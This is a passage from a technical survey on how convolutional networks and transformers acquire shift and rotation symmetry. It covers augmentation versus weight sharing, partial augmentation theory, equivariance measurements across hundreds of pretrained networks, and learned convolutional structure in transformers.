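With $d = 1{,}024$, $r = 16$ and $p = 3$, these expressions come to about a million for the tied and augmented networks and 17 million for the untied one. The upper and lower bounds match, so in this model augmentation saves as many examples as weight sharing does. When $\sigma$ is purely quadratic, the rates are $d$ and $rd$, which differ by the same factor of $r$. In that case, the learners can find only the space that the shifted copies span, because the labels generally do not determine the individual copies.

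### Why averaging the gradient helps

Augmentation does not change the expected loss. A shifted Gaussian input is as likely as the original and has the same label, so the average gradient moves each filter in the same direction with or without the shifted copies.

The gradient from a single example is also very noisy, because each copy of the feature accounts for only about $1/r$ of the variance in the labels, and the other $r-1$ copies act as noise for a filter moving towards one of them. Averaging the gradient over $r$ shifts divides the variance of this noise by about $r$, which allows steps $r$ times as long. One long step then makes the same average progress as $r$ ordinary steps on fresh examples and accumulates the same amount of noise.

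Augmentation matches weight sharing even more closely than the rates suggest. Since $w \cdot \Pi^k x = \Pi^{-k} w \cdot x$, sliding a filter over the input gives the same $r$ numbers as sliding the input under the filter. Each augmented filter's gradient is therefore a constant multiple of the tied network's gradient. If the step sizes compensate for that constant, the two networks follow the same path from the same starting weights, as they do in Waber and colleagues' simulations.

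This exact match relies on an unusual loss, $-y f(x)$, where $y$ is the label and $f(x)$ is the network's output. Because the loss is proportional to the output, averaging the losses is the same as averaging the outputs, and no filter affects another's gradient. Neither is true of squared error. The lower bounds also apply only to this form of gradient descent with the chosen step sizes, so another training method might need fewer examples. The theorem describes when a network finds the feature, which happens before it predicts accurately.

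Augmentation reduces the number of examples needed, but not the total computation. It needs $r$ gradient calculations per example, so the augmented network does about as many in total as the untied network does on $r$ times as many examples. The tied network also applies its filter $r$ times per example, but it needs only one filter. An untied network needs slightly more than $r \ln r$ filters to find all $r$ copies of the feature, because the random starting weights determine which copy each filter finds. For $r = 16$, that means applying at least 45 filters at 16 shifts each, or 720 filter applications per example, compared with 16 for the tied network.

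### Using only some of the transformations

A 32×32 image has 1,024 cyclic shifts, so training on all of them is usually too expensive. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, work out what happens when training uses a random sample of $k$ transformations. They study projection estimators, which predict with a weighted sum of $M$ fixed functions and estimate each weight by a simple average over the training data. If $M_{\text{inv}}$ is the number of independent invariant functions among their combinations, the error after $n$ examples is of order

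$$\frac{M_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{M}{nk}.$$

The first term is the error with full augmentation. The second comes from the parts of the predictor that violate the symmetry, which $k$ random copies cancel only partly. Once $k$ exceeds about $M/M_{\text{inv}}$, the first term dominates and further copies barely reduce the error.

For a very large group, this threshold can be far smaller than the number of transformations. In the earlier example, quadratic functions of five pixels had 15 coefficients, and invariance to all 120 reorderings reduced these to two. The threshold is $15/2 = 7.5$, so about eight random reorderings would give an error of the same order as all 120.

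This result helps much less with shifts. Invariance to the five cyclic shifts leaves three coefficients, so the threshold is $15/3 = 5$, the full number of shifts. For richer classes of functions, Bietti and colleagues showed that the invariant fraction approaches one over the size of the group, so the threshold approaches the size of the group too. A sample of shifts therefore provides only part of the reduction in error, roughly in proportion to the sample's size. For example, with 1,024 possible shifts and $M/M_{\text{inv}} = 1{,}024$, the formula gives a 31-fold reduction in error for 32 random shifts.

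The theorem covers finite groups and continuous ones such as rotations, but it assumes the inputs are spread evenly over each orbit. It also fixes one set of transformations in advance, whereas neural network training usually draws a new transformation each time an image is used, so a long run covers much more of the group. This may be why augmentation worked so well in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, where training on the small datasets lasted thousands of epochs.

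### Approximate and exact symmetry

Reducing the error and making the predictor symmetric are different goals, and they need different numbers of copies. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, start with an arbitrary fixed model and average its outputs over some of the transformations in a finite group $G$. They measure asymmetry by the mean squared change in the output under a random transformation. Reducing this to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value takes at most on the order of

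$$\frac{\log |G|}{\varepsilon}$$

transformations. Removing it completely takes all $|G|$ of them if the class of possible models is rich enough.

The paper's constant is at most 8/3 for this measure. With 1,024 possible shifts, averaging over about 185 is therefore enough to reduce the asymmetry to a tenth. The logarithm appears because one set of shifts must work for every model in the class. For a single model, ten random shifts achieve the same reduction on average, because the mean square of the asymmetric part is inversely proportional to the number of shifts.

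This theorem concerns averaging at prediction time, and the paper leaves data augmentation to future work. For projection estimators, averaging and augmentation are equivalent, because training on several transformed datasets together gives the average of the predictors trained on each one. Tahmasebi and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that augmentation also requires the whole group, in general, to achieve exact invariance. The equivalence does not hold for deep networks, because their output is not linear in the training data.

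Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026), in *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, fit polynomials by least squares to the energy of three particles on a circle or a sphere. This energy does not change when all three particles rotate together. With $T$ random rotations of each training example, the asymmetry of the fitted polynomial falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rotations. Tahmasebi and Weber, who measure asymmetry by its square, find the same rate, although the two papers' conclusions sound like opposites.

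The two papers differ over how much symmetry is enough. Klintebäck and colleagues study simulations of moving particles, in which exact rotational symmetry keeps angular momentum constant. When they used a slightly asymmetric energy, angular momentum drifted far from its correct value over millions of time steps. But when the goal is to find a stable arrangement of atoms, a small asymmetry causes only a small error. Image classification seems closer to this second case, since a small change in a network's scores usually leaves the predicted class unchanged.

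Carefully chosen rotations can make a polynomial exactly symmetric. On a circle, where a rotation is a continuous shift, a polynomial of degree $K$ needs $K + 1$ equally spaced rotations. In three dimensions, the number needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the degree. Klintebäck and colleagues list published sets of 960 rotations for degree 14 and 207,576 for degree 51. They note that their results may not carry over to deep networks.

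### A controlled experiment on rotations

The theorems predict a saving equal to the size of the group, but few experiments have measured how the saving changes with that size. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) did so with a pattern of $n$ petals around a point in the plane. The label indicates whether a location lies on a petal or in a gap, so it stays the same under rotation by $1/n$ of a turn. Adly randomly flipped 5% of the labels.

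Every model used the same small network, with two hidden layers and 1,185 weights. The equivariant model averaged the network's output over the $n$ correct rotations of the input. A control model averaged over the same number of rotations but spaced them at 0.7 times the correct angle, so that they did not match the pattern. (Adly calls this the wrong group, although these rotations do not strictly form a group.) The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy:

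| Petals | Correct rotations | No constraint | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached with 6,400 |

With 12 petals, the correct symmetry reduced the number of examples needed 16-fold, while theory predicted 12-fold. Constraining the network to the wrong rotations was worse than no constraint in every row. Having fewer functions to choose from therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit, because the wrong constraint restricts the network similarly. A penalty on large weights, which also restricts the network, didn't help either.

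The size of the saving is much less certain. Adly summarises it as the slope of the saving against the number of petals, both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 means that doubling the size of the group doubles the saving. The estimated slope was 1.28, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05 that does not include variation between training runs. An interval that includes this variation runs from −0.63 to 1.72, so the data are compatible with no saving.

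That second interval comes from a smaller replication with new random seeds, in which the slope was only 0.47 and the saving for 12 petals was twofold instead of 16-fold. Another run, with more finely spaced training set sizes, gave a slope of −0.82 with an interval too wide to be informative. Adly calls the study exploratory because the design was not preregistered and the analysis changed after the first results.

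Adly's claim that the wrong rotations are worse than no constraint also needs qualifying. The slope for the correct rotations exceeded that for the wrong ones by 1.97, with an interval of 0.79 to 3.26. Adly cites this interval as evidence, but it doesn't compare the wrong rotations with no constraint. The direct comparison gave a slope of −0.77, with an interval that includes zero. The raw counts are more persuasive, because with three to eight petals the wrong rotations required at least four times as many examples as no constraint.

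### Averaging at test time

Adly also trained an unconstrained network on all $n$ rotations of each example. With three or more petals, the network never reached 80% accuracy in the main experiment, even with 6,400 examples. When Adly averaged its predictions over the rotations at test time as well, its accuracy was identical to the equivariant model's after every epoch.

The augmented model had to match the equivariant model exactly, because the training procedure averaged the network's outputs over the rotations before computing the loss. With the same averaging added at test time, the two models perform the same computation.

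The failure without test-time averaging has a similar cause. Suppose a positive output means "petal", and the network gives 5 for one rotation of a point on a petal and −3 for another. The training loss is computed on the average, 1, which has the correct sign, but without averaging the network misclassifies the second rotation. Ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each rotated copy, so it would penalise the −3. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, which might have done much better.

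Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary augmentation can substitute for built-in symmetry when data is scarce. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) cites a texture classification experiment in which a rotation-invariant architecture outperformed CNNs trained on rotated images. Brehmer and colleagues found no such gap on small datasets. Different training lengths could explain the disagreement, because a network needs time to learn from many transformed copies.

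### Photographs with centred subjects

Most of the theory assumes that an image is as likely as any of its shifts. Photographs violate this assumption because people usually center their subject. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes this bias in ImageNet and in two datasets meant to test networks on unusual images. Azulay and Weiss illustrate it with the eyes of Tibetan terriers, which appear mostly in one part of the frame and at similar distances from each other.

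A network trained on such images has few examples of objects near the edge. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) reports that the accuracy of CNNs drops significantly as an object approaches the border, and that augmentation and architectural changes reduce this drop. But the bias does not explain all of a network's sensitivity to shifts. Objects in aerial images have no preferred place in the frame, yet *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) found detectors only somewhat more robust on these images than on ordinary photographs. It concluded that the way photographers frame objects was not a major factor.

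A network can also benefit from objects appearing more often in some positions than in others. A sofa is usually near the bottom of a photograph, so an object's height in the frame is a clue to what it is, even though moving the sofa would not change its label. An invariant network cannot use this clue, and full augmentation removes it from the training data by showing every object equally often at every height. The usual small random shifts, such as up to four pixels in a 32-pixel image, remove much less of it because an object near the bottom stays near the bottom.

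### When discarding position or orientation hurts

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) studied this loss of information for rotations in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*. They first measured how unevenly orientations are distributed in a dataset by training a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly rotated ones. If all orientations are equally common, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. If every example has one recognisable orientation and there are four possible quarter turns, the maximum is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the example unchanged. The classifier reached 86.9% on the MNIST handwritten digits and 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes that can be rotated by any angle.

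They then compared the accuracy of models with and without rotated training examples:

| Training | Test examples | MNIST | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| Rotated | Original | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Original | Rotated | 40.7% | 16.9% |
| Rotated | Rotated | 97.6% | 62.4% |
| Equivariant network | Original | 98.0% | 60.1% |

Augmentation and built-in equivariance both reduced accuracy on the original test examples, slightly for digits and severely for shapes. Orientation can help identify an object, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 and a chair is easier to recognise if it is always upright. But models trained only on the original orientations failed on rotated test examples. Discarding orientation is therefore a mistake only if future examples will have the same preferred orientations as the training set.

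Lawrence and colleagues also analysed linear regression with truly invariant labels. Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee that averaging predictions never increases the error no longer holds when the data are asymmetric. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label is their sum, which stays the same if they swap places. If the second pixel is almost always close to zero, its weight hardly affects the fit, and noise might lead to weights of $(1, -1)$, which predict well on typical images. Averaging the predictions over both orders changes the weights to $(0, 0)$, so the prediction is always zero. Training on both orders avoids this because the swapped images push the weights towards $(1, 1)$.

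They prove that full augmentation always helps in this kind of regression when examples sufficiently outnumber features and large weights aren't penalized. With more features than examples, it can hurt. A feature that changes under the symmetry may be strongly correlated with an invariant feature that determines the label, and augmentation prevents the model from using that correlation. Augmentation can hurt even on perfectly symmetric data if the number of invariant features is close to the number of examples and large weights aren't penalized.

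*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, 2022) shows that ordinary data augmentation can be suboptimal because it treats original and transformed examples alike. An optimal learner has to distinguish between them when some transformed images never occur in practice and the best available model is wrong about those images.

Augmentation can still help when the data are asymmetric. Lawrence and colleagues' classifier identified unrotated molecules 98.3% of the time in QM9, a large chemistry dataset, yet augmentation usually improved predictions of the molecules' properties or did no significant harm. In QM7b, a smaller dataset with a similar bias, augmentation roughly halved the error in predicting how electric charge is distributed, and an equivariant network did better still. Orientation alone predicted the labels poorly in these datasets, but noticeably better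 than chance in ModelNet40.

They suggest that small parts of a molecule may also have a weaker preferred orientation than the whole. When they gave the classifier only small groups of neighbouring atoms from QM9, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. Photographs could be similar. Even if most dogs are in the centre of the frame, edges and patches of fur occur all over it, so a filter that detects them can still learn from many positions.

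## How much shift symmetry networks acquire through training

A network can learn shift symmetry from augmentation, but a gain in accuracy does not prove that it has. Shifting the inputs of a trained network tests this more directly. In the largest survey of this kind, transformers were about as stable under small shifts as CNNs of the same accuracy. Later measurements showed that the early layers of transformers are still less equivariant than those of CNNs.

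### Measuring stability under shifts

Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same after a shift. It can cover shifts of any size, but it misses changes in the class probabilities that don't change the most likely class. It also depends on which shifts the tester chooses. Gruver and colleagues found that testing single layers with whole-pixel shifts misses the aliasing from nonlinear steps, which appears only under fractional shifts.

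Their own measure, local equivariance error, uses an infinitesimal shift. Shift the input by a small amount $t$, compute the output, and undo the change that an equivariant function would have made. The rate at which the result changes with $t$ is called the Lie derivative:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, T'_{-t}\, f(T_t x)\,\Big|_{t=0}.$$

The local equivariance error is the average of $\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x) \rVert^2 / m$ over many images, where $m$ is the number of outputs. A classifier's label should not change when the image shifts, so its output does not have to be shifted back, and $\mathcal{L}f(x)$ is the rate at which the outputs change with the shift. Suppose a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 for a photograph, and 0.79 and 0.21 after a shift by 1% of its width. Assuming a constant slope, the outputs change at rates of −1 and +1 per image width, and the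 error for this image is $((-1)^2 + 1^2)/2 = 1$.

Because the measure is a derivative, the chain rule splits it into contributions from each layer. For a layer $h$ followed by a layer $g$,

$$\mathcal{L}(g \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}g)(h(x)) + J_g\, (\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $h(x)$. Each layer therefore contributes its own error, multiplied by the amount by which later layers amplify or shrink it.

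A low error for small shifts does not guarantee stability under large ones. A large shift is a sequence of tiny ones, so the total change in a classifier's output is

$$f(T_s x) - f(x) = \int_0^s \frac{d}{dt} f(T_t x)\, dt.$$

The tests measure the derivative only for photographs as people took them, with the subject usually near the centre, so they don't show what the derivative is once the subject has moved 80 pixels towards the edge. A derivative of zero would guarantee an unchanging output only if it held for every possible image. Small changes can also add up over a long shift. If the probability of "cat" starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.005 per pixel, a one-pixel shift makes almost no difference, but a 100-pixel shift reduces it to 0.4. Gruver and colleagues call their measure a proxy for full equivariance, and note that stability under a shift by 75% of the image might not be desirable.

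Both measures also give a perfect score to a network that labels every image "cat", so they are informative only alongside accuracy.

### A survey of 410 networks

Gruver and colleagues (2022) applied these measures to 410 pretrained image classifiers, the broadest survey at the time. The classifiers included CNNs, vision transformers and Mixers, which replace attention with fully connected layers that combine information across patches. The networks also differed in size, training recipe and amount of training data.

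Lower translation error correlated strongly and consistently with higher accuracy on ImageNet. Among networks of the same accuracy, the survey found no significant difference in translation error between CNNs and the other designs. Many transformers and Mixers were more equivariant than many CNNs. The trends were similar when Gruver and colleagues measured consistency under 10-pixel shifts, or the average change in the output under random shifts of up to 5 pixels. These checks do not cover large shifts either, since 10 pixels is less than 5% of the width of a 224-pixel image.

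One reason is that strides and nonlinear steps weaken the symmetry built into CNNs. In transformers and Mixers, cutting the image into patches, which acts as a long stride, contributed most to the error. Layer normalisation, self-attention and the small networks that process each token contributed the rest in fairly equal shares. All these designs therefore start with similar flaws, and Gruver and colleagues argue that a large network with a good training recipe can learn to compensate for them.

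They also compared ways to reduce equivariance error. Adding Zhang's blur before subsampling made a ResNet-50 more equivariant, but using a larger network, more training data or a more modern training recipe generally had a much greater effect. The gain was smaller for ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, where better augmentation or pretraining on more images reduced the error by about as much as the blur had for ResNet-50. The improved recipe relied heavily on Mixup and CutMix, which have no obvious connection to shifts.

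The learned symmetry was weaker on new images. Equivariance error was higher on ImageNet test images than on training images, and higher still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. It increased by similar amounts in CNNs and transformers. A symmetry guaranteed by the architecture, as in Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive networks, does not weaken on new images.

A separate experiment on rotations suggests that pretraining can make a transformer competitive with networks built for this symmetry. Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images and fine-tuned it on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Its error was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network and 0.68% for the best rotation-equivariant design tested. However, the transformer had been trained on far more images.

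### Why accurate networks may be more stable

The correlation across 410 networks does not show that equivariance makes a network more accurate, because a better training recipe or a larger dataset could improve both. Gruver and colleagues found the same relationship for rotation, shearing and even hyperbolic rotation, which stretches an image in one direction while squeezing it in another. No common training method encourages stability under hyperbolic rotation, so they suspect that accurate networks have learned to reduce aliasing in general.

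Confidence could also produce part of the correlation. The layer-by-layer analysis uses the network's class probabilities as its outputs. With two classes, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, a factor of 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. The same change in the scores therefore causes a squared error more than 600 times smaller in the confident network. Confidence also improves consistency, because the predicted class is less likely to change when the scores are further apart.

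A causal test would change only the symmetry. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive grid comes close to this, and it did not improve accuracy overall when training included shifted images. But they used the full CIFAR-10 dataset, so equivariance could still improve accuracy when there are fewer images.

### Symmetry inside the network

A classifier can have a stable output even if its inner layers are not equivariant. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured equivariance in the inner layers directly. They computed the feature maps of a shifted image, shifted the feature maps of the original by the same amount, and correlated the two. They tested four CNNs, a ViT and a Mixer on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with diagonal shifts of 1 to 32 pixels.

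The CNNs were more equivariant than the ViT and the Mixer in the early and middle layers. This is compatible with the larger survey, which compared whole networks, because a transformer can carry position information through most of its layers and discard it near the end. Similarly, the classifier trained on DINOv2's features learned to ignore the position information in them.

The same distinction helps explain a disagreement about network size. Gruver and colleagues found that larger networks were more equivariant. Bruintjes and colleagues found that making a CNN up to eight times wider reduced the equivariance of its inner layers on CIFAR-10, but didn't change the invariance of its final layer. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network has to use its channels more efficiently, which favours features that work at any position.

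Random crops and RandAugment made the middle and late layers of a 44-layer ResNet more equivariant. Horizontal flips had no clear effect, and CutMix made the middle layers slightly less equivariant. CutMix alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement that Gruver and colleagues found with the modern recipe. Bruintjes and colleagues also report that equivariance in the early and middle layers correlates with ImageNet accuracy, but this is based on only six networks.

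*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) presents a newer measure that does not require the tester to specify how the features should move. It gives each layer two scores between 0 and 1. The equivariance score measures how well a linear map can relate the spatial patterns for an image to those for its transformed version. The invariance score also requires the patterns to stay in the same place. When a feature map was moved in a check with known transformations, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score fell sharply. Unrelated features scored close to zero on both.

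Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with and without augmentation, then tested both on images with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Augmentation increased both equivariance and invariance. The equivariance score in the deeper layers was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it, while the invariance score in the deepest layer was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it. In an ordinary training run, the scores settled within the first 10 of 200 epochs.

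They also compared networks pretrained on ImageNet:

| Network | Equivariance, first layers | Equivariance, last layers | Invariance, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| ViT-Base | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Mixer-Base | 0.36 | about 0.60 | about 0.09 |

The CNN starts with a large advantage, as in Bruintjes and colleagues' tests, but loses most of it by the last layers. The ViT's predictions may still be stable despite its low invariance score, because the analysis leaves out the class token, from which a standard ViT computes its label. The remaining tokens can encode position without affecting that label.

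These scores do not isolate translation, because the test combines shifts with rotation and scaling. A network can also score well when the outputs for the original and transformed inputs are related by a linear map that is not a shift. In the example with six numbers and a filter, doubling the output at the fourth position meant that the output no longer moved with the input. But a linear map can still turn the original output into the output for a shifted signal, by halving the fourth value, shifting all the values, and doubling the new fourth value. The equivariance score for that shift would be perfect.

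Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, describe the opposite problem, measures that assume too much. Applying an edge filter to an image rotated by 180 degrees gives the original edge map, rotated and with every sign reversed. This is a fixed transformation of the output, so the filter meets the requirement for equivariance, but a test that expects only a rotation would report a large error. Schlesinger and colleagues instead test whether the outputs for the original and transformed images determine each other. Across all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels, the edge filter scored a perfect 1 at 180 degrees and 0.195 at 90 degrees, where the symmetry fails.

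A perfect score on this test is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient, because any function that preserves all the information in an image gets one, even a fixed scrambling of its pixels. For large networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use an approximate version that compares how similar the network's features are for different pairs of images. By this measure, augmentation usually made standard networks more consistent under transformations, though most of the evidence concerns rotations.

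### Local filters in fully connected networks

These measurements show how much symmetry a network has, but not how training produces it. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, studied this by training a fully connected network with one hidden layer to distinguish fine random textures from coarse ones. The textures are artificial images with the same statistics at every position. To make each image, they generated smooth Gaussian noise and applied a function that pushes the pixels towards two extreme values, which creates sharp edges.

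With 100 hidden units and 28×28 images, the network reached over 98% accuracy. About half the units developed local filters, with large weights in one small region and almost none elsewhere. The other half developed wave patterns that covered the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured locality with

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1 if a unit has a single non-zero weight and 1/784 if its weights are spread evenly over all 784 pixels.

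When the number of units was close to the number of pixels, the local filters covered the whole input. They had similar shapes at different positions and closely resembled the filters of a CNN trained on the same task. The fully connected network had therefore learned approximate versions of locality and weight sharing.

Shift symmetry in the data was not enough to produce localized filters. In a control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt used Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but without sharp edges. The network was almost as accurate, but every unit developed a wave pattern instead.

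This is because pairwise correlations completely determine these Gaussian images. Since the correlation between two pixels depends only on their offset, the correlation matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. Sharp edges add correlations among groups of four pixels that the pairwise correlations do not determine. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, these extra correlations concentrated the weights in a small region, and when they were removed from the training equations, the weights formed only waves.

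The learned structure did not reduce the amount of training data needed. The experiments with fixed training sets used 100,000 examples per pixel, which is 40 million images for a 20×20 input. A CNN has this structure before training. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not develop it when trained in the usual way on real image classification tasks.

### Learning which patches belong together

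In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) prove a related result for a simplified transformer. Each of their artificial images has $D$ patches, divided into fixed groups of equal size. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains a certain feature with the same sign, and this sign is the label. Each patch outside the group has a small chance of containing the feature with a random sign, and every patch contains noise.

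Suppose a group of four patches has the values $(+1, +1, +1, +1)$, while the other groups contain six scattered −1s and one +1. The correct label is plus, but the sum over all patches is −1. A model that only applies a function to a weighted sum of the patches is wrong at least one time in eight. The transformer can do better by adding up the patches within each group and ignoring small totals, but it must first learn which patches belong together.

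Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent discovers the groups of patches. Early in training, the network learns the feature. The attention weights between patches of the same group then grow much faster than the others, because the features reliably agree with the label only within a group. By the end of training, each patch's highest attention weights are on patches in its own group. The result holds for a number of training examples that grows as some power of the patch dimension. They also show that a transformer could solve the task without learning the groups, so the structure comes from training and not from the task alone.

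Learning the groups also reduces the number of examples needed for later tasks. If a new task has the same groups but a different feature, the number of examples the pretrained network needs grows only as a power of $\log D$, compared with a power of $D$ for an algorithm without information about the groups.

The proof makes strong assumptions, namely that the network has one layer and one head and that its attention weights depend on the patches' positions but not their contents. On ImageNet, a small ViT with attention restricted in this way scored 68.9%, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary version. The data also matter, as they did for Ingrosso and Goldt. When the patches contained only independent Gaussian noise and a small convolutional network determined the labels, a one-layer transformer classified the images well, but its positional encodings did not reflect the groups.

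This transformer learns something closer to locality than to shift symmetry. It already applies the same weights to every patch, and training only determines which patches to combine. The groups of patches also stay fixed, so shifting an image by one patch can split a feature between two groups.

Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 images into blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every image. This made CNNs much less accurate when the blocks were small, but had no effect on a ViT with 2-pixel patches. Patches that were neighbours in the original images ended up with similar learned positional encodings, even where the rearrangement had separated them. The ViT had learned from the data which patches belong together. It had no initial preference for adjacent patches, so it also started with no advantage on ordinary photographs.

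### Subtracting a landmark

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (October 2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues identified a way a transformer can learn to ignore shifts. They trained small transformers, with two blocks and about 51,000 weights, to recognise three-dimensional objects such as chairs and tables. Each object was a cloud of 1,024 points, and each token contained the coordinates of one point. The networks had no positional encodings, and training included several randomly shifted copies of each object.

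The networks needed only a few copies of each object to learn to ignore shifts. In the first block, nearly all the attention went to a single point, and it often stayed on that point when the whole object moved. The block then subtracted information about this landmark from every token, leaving positions relative to the landmark. In one dimension, points at 2, 5 and 9 with a landmark at 2 become 0, 3 and 7. If the object moves by 10, the points are at 12, 15 and 19 and the landmark is at 12, so they again become 0, 3 and 7.

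The landmark does not have to be a single point. Let $a_j$ be attention weights that add up to 1 and do not change when the object moves by $t$. Then

$$(x_i + t) - \sum_j a_j (x_j + t) = x_i - \sum_j a_j x_j,$$

so subtracting any such weighted average also cancels the shift. Equal weights would subtract the centre of the cloud, and weights concentrated on nearby points would resemble a convolution. The attention patterns ruled out both of these possibilities in the trained networks, because the weight fell on one point that all the tokens shared.

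Two further results support the idea of subtraction. Across the test set, the attention step's output pointed in roughly the opposite direction to its input, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained reduced networks containing only attention and layer normalisation. When each block added the attention output to the original tokens, as transformers normally do, the reduced network learned to classify shapes accurately and to ignore shifts. Without this addition, which makes the subtraction possible, the network could not do both.

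The evidence for the complete networks is still indirect, because removing the addition disables more than the landmark calculation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave targeted interventions to future work. One such intervention would be to force the attention onto a different point and check whether the output changes as predicted.

The learned invariance was less reliable for shifts larger than those in training. In a separate test, the training shifts ranged from 0 to 1.5 and the new ones from 1.5 to 3, for objects with coordinates between −1 and 1. The transformer still recognised many objects and was slightly more accurate than PointNet, a network designed for point clouds. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and adds up the results, fell almost to chance. Translation was still the hardest to extrapolate of the transformations tested, which also included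 rotation, reflection and scaling. It was also the hardest in predicting properties of molecules, where performance on larger shifts depended more on the number of augmented copies.

A likely reason is that subtraction cancels a shift of any size only if the attention weights stay the same, and training encourages this only for shifts in the training data. Ordinary attention scores depend on the coordinates themselves, so a large enough shift can change which point receives the attention. A network designed to subtract a fixed landmark would not have this problem.

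Nobody has yet shown that image transformers use this method, and there is reason to doubt that they could use it in the same form. Moving a point cloud adds the same vector to every token, so subtracting one token from another removes it. Moving a photograph by one patch instead gives each grid position the contents of its neighbour, while the positional encodings stay fixed. Shifts smaller than a patch also change the pixels inside each patch. Neither kind of shift adds a common vector that subtraction could remove, so an image transformer would have to learn shift symmetry another way.

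## Giving transformers convolutional structure through teachers and starting weights

Ordinary training gives a transformer only part of the structure that a CNN has from the start. Researchers have tried to supply the rest by choosing the transformer's starting weights or by training it to imitate a CNN. With either method, the network can still be an ordinary transformer, so it can depart from convolution where something else fits the data better.

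### Releasing a CNN from its constraints

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, tested when during training the convolutional constraint matters. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10, stopped at a chosen epoch and converted it into a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function. They then continued training without the constraint.

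The conversion writes each convolution as a full matrix, like the 6×6 one for the edge detector in the first section. Training the CNN keeps the matrix's zeros at zero and its repeated entries equal, but after the conversion, gradient descent can change all 36 entries independently.

The CNN reached about 72% accuracy, and a fully connected network with ordinary random weights reached 55% to 57.5%. A network converted from an untrained CNN reached 62.5%, so convolutional structure in the starting weights alone closed less than half of the gap to the CNN. Networks converted after the CNN had trained for about 20 epochs did slightly better than the CNN.

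d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the constraint helps mainly early in training, when it steers the network away from solutions that fit the training images but generalise poorly. This is compatible with the lower bounds that Li and colleagues proved for FCNs, which assume starting weights that favour no direction in pixel space. A converted CNN starts with weights that strongly favour local patterns. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) interprets the experiment as evidence that gradient descent has difficulty reaching convolution-like weights from an ordinary start.

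The converted networks stayed close to convolution even though they were not constrained to do so. Weights outside the original filter windows never exceeded 8% of the total norm, compared with about 97% in an ordinary FCN. In the first layer, these weights developed faint silhouettes of objects. They were useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with the local filters.

The conversion releases locality and weight sharing at once, so the experiment does not separate their effects. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest releasing only the weight sharing, mainly because a fully connected copy of a CNN needs so much memory. This would also show how much of the benefit depends on each constraint.

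### Attention heads that can stop being convolutions

*ConViT*, by an overlapping group of researchers, applies the same idea to transformers. As an earlier section explained, attention can reproduce a convolution if each head attends to one fixed offset. ConViT starts ten of its twelve attention layers in a softer version of this arrangement and gives each head a trainable gate $g$:

$$a_{ij} = (1-g)\,c_{ij} + g\,r_{ij}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}.$$

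The weights $c_{ij}$ come from the queries and keys, as in ordinary attention, and the weights $r_{ij}$ depend only on the offset between the two patches. The trainable number $\lambda$ starts at 1, so position initially determines 73% of the attention. If training lowers $g$ to zero, the head becomes an ordinary attention head.

The two sets of weights each have their own softmax. In a version that added the position scores to the content scores before a single softmax, the position scores were so large that the content scores had little effect. That version learned faster at first but ended with lower accuracy.

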